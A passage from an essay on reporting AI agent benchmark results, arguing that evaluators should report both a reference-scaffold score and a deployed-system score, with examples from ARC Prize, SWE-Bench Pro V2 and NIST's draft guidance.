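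The reference scaffold will eventually have to change too. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several scaffolds after OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for two models, o3 and o4-mini. More often, a scaffold becomes a poor way to run current models. The evaluator should then give the new version a new name and run some models from the series in both versions, ideally including the newest and a much weaker one. It is best to do this before providers withdraw the older models.

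The table shows two invented outcomes of such an overlap.

| Invented example | Old scaffold | New scaffold, first outcome | New scaffold, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest old model | 40% | 46% | 39% |
| Middle old model | 55% | 62% | 63% |
| Strongest old model | 70% | 75% | 82% |

In the first outcome, the new scaffold raises each model's log-odds by between 0.25 and 0.29. The shift is nearly constant, so the evaluator can estimate what later models would have scored in the old series. A new model that scores 80% with the new scaffold would have scored about 75% with the old one. The 75% belongs on the chart only as an estimate, next to the model's actual score.

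In the second outcome, the shifts are −0.04, 0.33 and 0.67. The new scaffold helps stronger models more, so no single correction can join the two series. The average shift of 0.32 would be far too small for the next model. The evaluator should end the old line, start a new one and show the three overlapping models on both lines.

In either case, the chart needs a visible break at the date of the change. ARC Prize had a small version of this problem when it changed its prompt in June and decided that retesting all six earlier models was too expensive. Retesting two of them at the same cost per model would have cost around $13,000 and given readers some idea of how much the new prompt affected scores.

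### What current reports do

ARC Prize's results for Astra come closest to the two-column form. ARC Prize reports a score and a total cost for each scaffold at six effort settings, and explains what each scaffold is used to test. It has promised to publish both scores on its leaderboard from now on, clearly labelled.

The presentation has two weaknesses. First, the summary compares the best Standard score, at max effort, with the best adapter score, at high effort, a gap of 37 points. When both use the same effort setting, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. Second, each result comes from a single run and is reported without an uncertainty interval. In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. This difference could be a real peculiarity of the model or mostly luck, and a second run would help show which.

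The adapter is also not a product that anyone uses, so the deployed-system column is still empty. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra built map readers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

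OpenAI's launch announcement advertised the 99.9%. It could have been clearer by giving both scores in one sentence: "At high effort, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context features and 54.8% in the standard scaffold, in one run of each."

Dan and colleagues report the details better. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, they define a system as a model, its effort setting and its scaffold, and they name all three in every row of their main results. They also give 95% intervals, software versions, the time limit, the network rules and the average spending per task, and they release the grade for every task.

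Their main table doesn't support a ranking of the models. Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent scored 97.5%, just above GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 96.9%, but the scaffolds and effort settings differ and the intervals overlap. Someone who copied the list without the scaffold column would present Kimi K3 as the stronger model without good evidence. Most of the Claude and GPT models appear only in their developers' own products, with no reference score beside them. Adding a reference run for Opus 5 would have cost around $1,900, based on the Claude Code runs' average of $2.90 per task.

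In the United States, the main guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers agent systems as well as language models. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

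The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and adopts its principles that a test should allow meaningful comparisons, resemble real use, and keep costs under control. For an agent, the first two often conflict, because customers may never use the shared scaffold that makes models comparable. When they do, an evaluator who reports only one score has to give up one of them, which is an argument for reporting both scores. The guide doesn't cover scaffold design and refers readers to the NIST draft, among other documents, for help with it.

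### Objections

No scaffold is neutral. Even a bare shell favours models whose developers trained them to use one. A reference scaffold can still be useful, but it has to be public and the same for every model, and the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results. It also helps if none of the companies in the comparison sells it. The claim then applies only to that scaffold, and running the top few models in a second one shows how much the results depend on the scaffold.

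A fixed scaffold also becomes outdated. The overlap runs described above let an evaluator replace it without losing the series, and the deployed-system column can help the evaluator decide when. If the gap between system score and reference score widens for one company, the cause may be a good match between that company's model and product. If it widens for several companies at once, the reference scaffold probably lacks something generally useful, as ARC Prize's did when it discarded the models' reasoning.

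Secrecy is harder to deal with. Vendors have strong commercial reasons to differentiate their scaffolds, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and many won't publish their prompts. An outsider can still test a closed product as a whole. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Code 2.1.278 and Codex 0.155.1 with web tools switched off, and someone else could repeat the test without seeing inside either product. But nobody could tell which part of the product produced the score, and the result holds only for the version tested.

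A vendor can also fill in much of the Harness Card, including time limits, spending, network access and the number of attempts, without revealing its design. If a company won't say whether its 90% score came from one attempt or the best of ten, the score shouldn't appear in a comparison.

The cost of crossed designs depends mostly on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models and three scaffolds, with 1,800 attempts, cost $216, compared with $67 for the "improved" scaffold alone. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, frontier models cost between $2.30 and $3 per task, so a grid of two models and two scaffolds would cost between $6,000 and $8,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company launching a model. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,500 in total, which few evaluators could afford for every release. The two runs at max effort account for only $43,400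 of that. When tasks are this expensive, an evaluator can use one effort setting, or test the second scaffold on a random sample of tasks and accept wider intervals.

The reference score is useful to the many buyers who don't use a finished product. A company that puts a model into its own software won't benefit from the vendor's scaffold, so a score of 71% in Heron Code could mislead it badly. The reference score of 62% is no guarantee either, but together with the scaffold's description it gives the company a result it can reproduce and then try to improve on. The last objection, that the reference score is useless to users because they only ever use systems, is largely true for someone choosing between two finished products.
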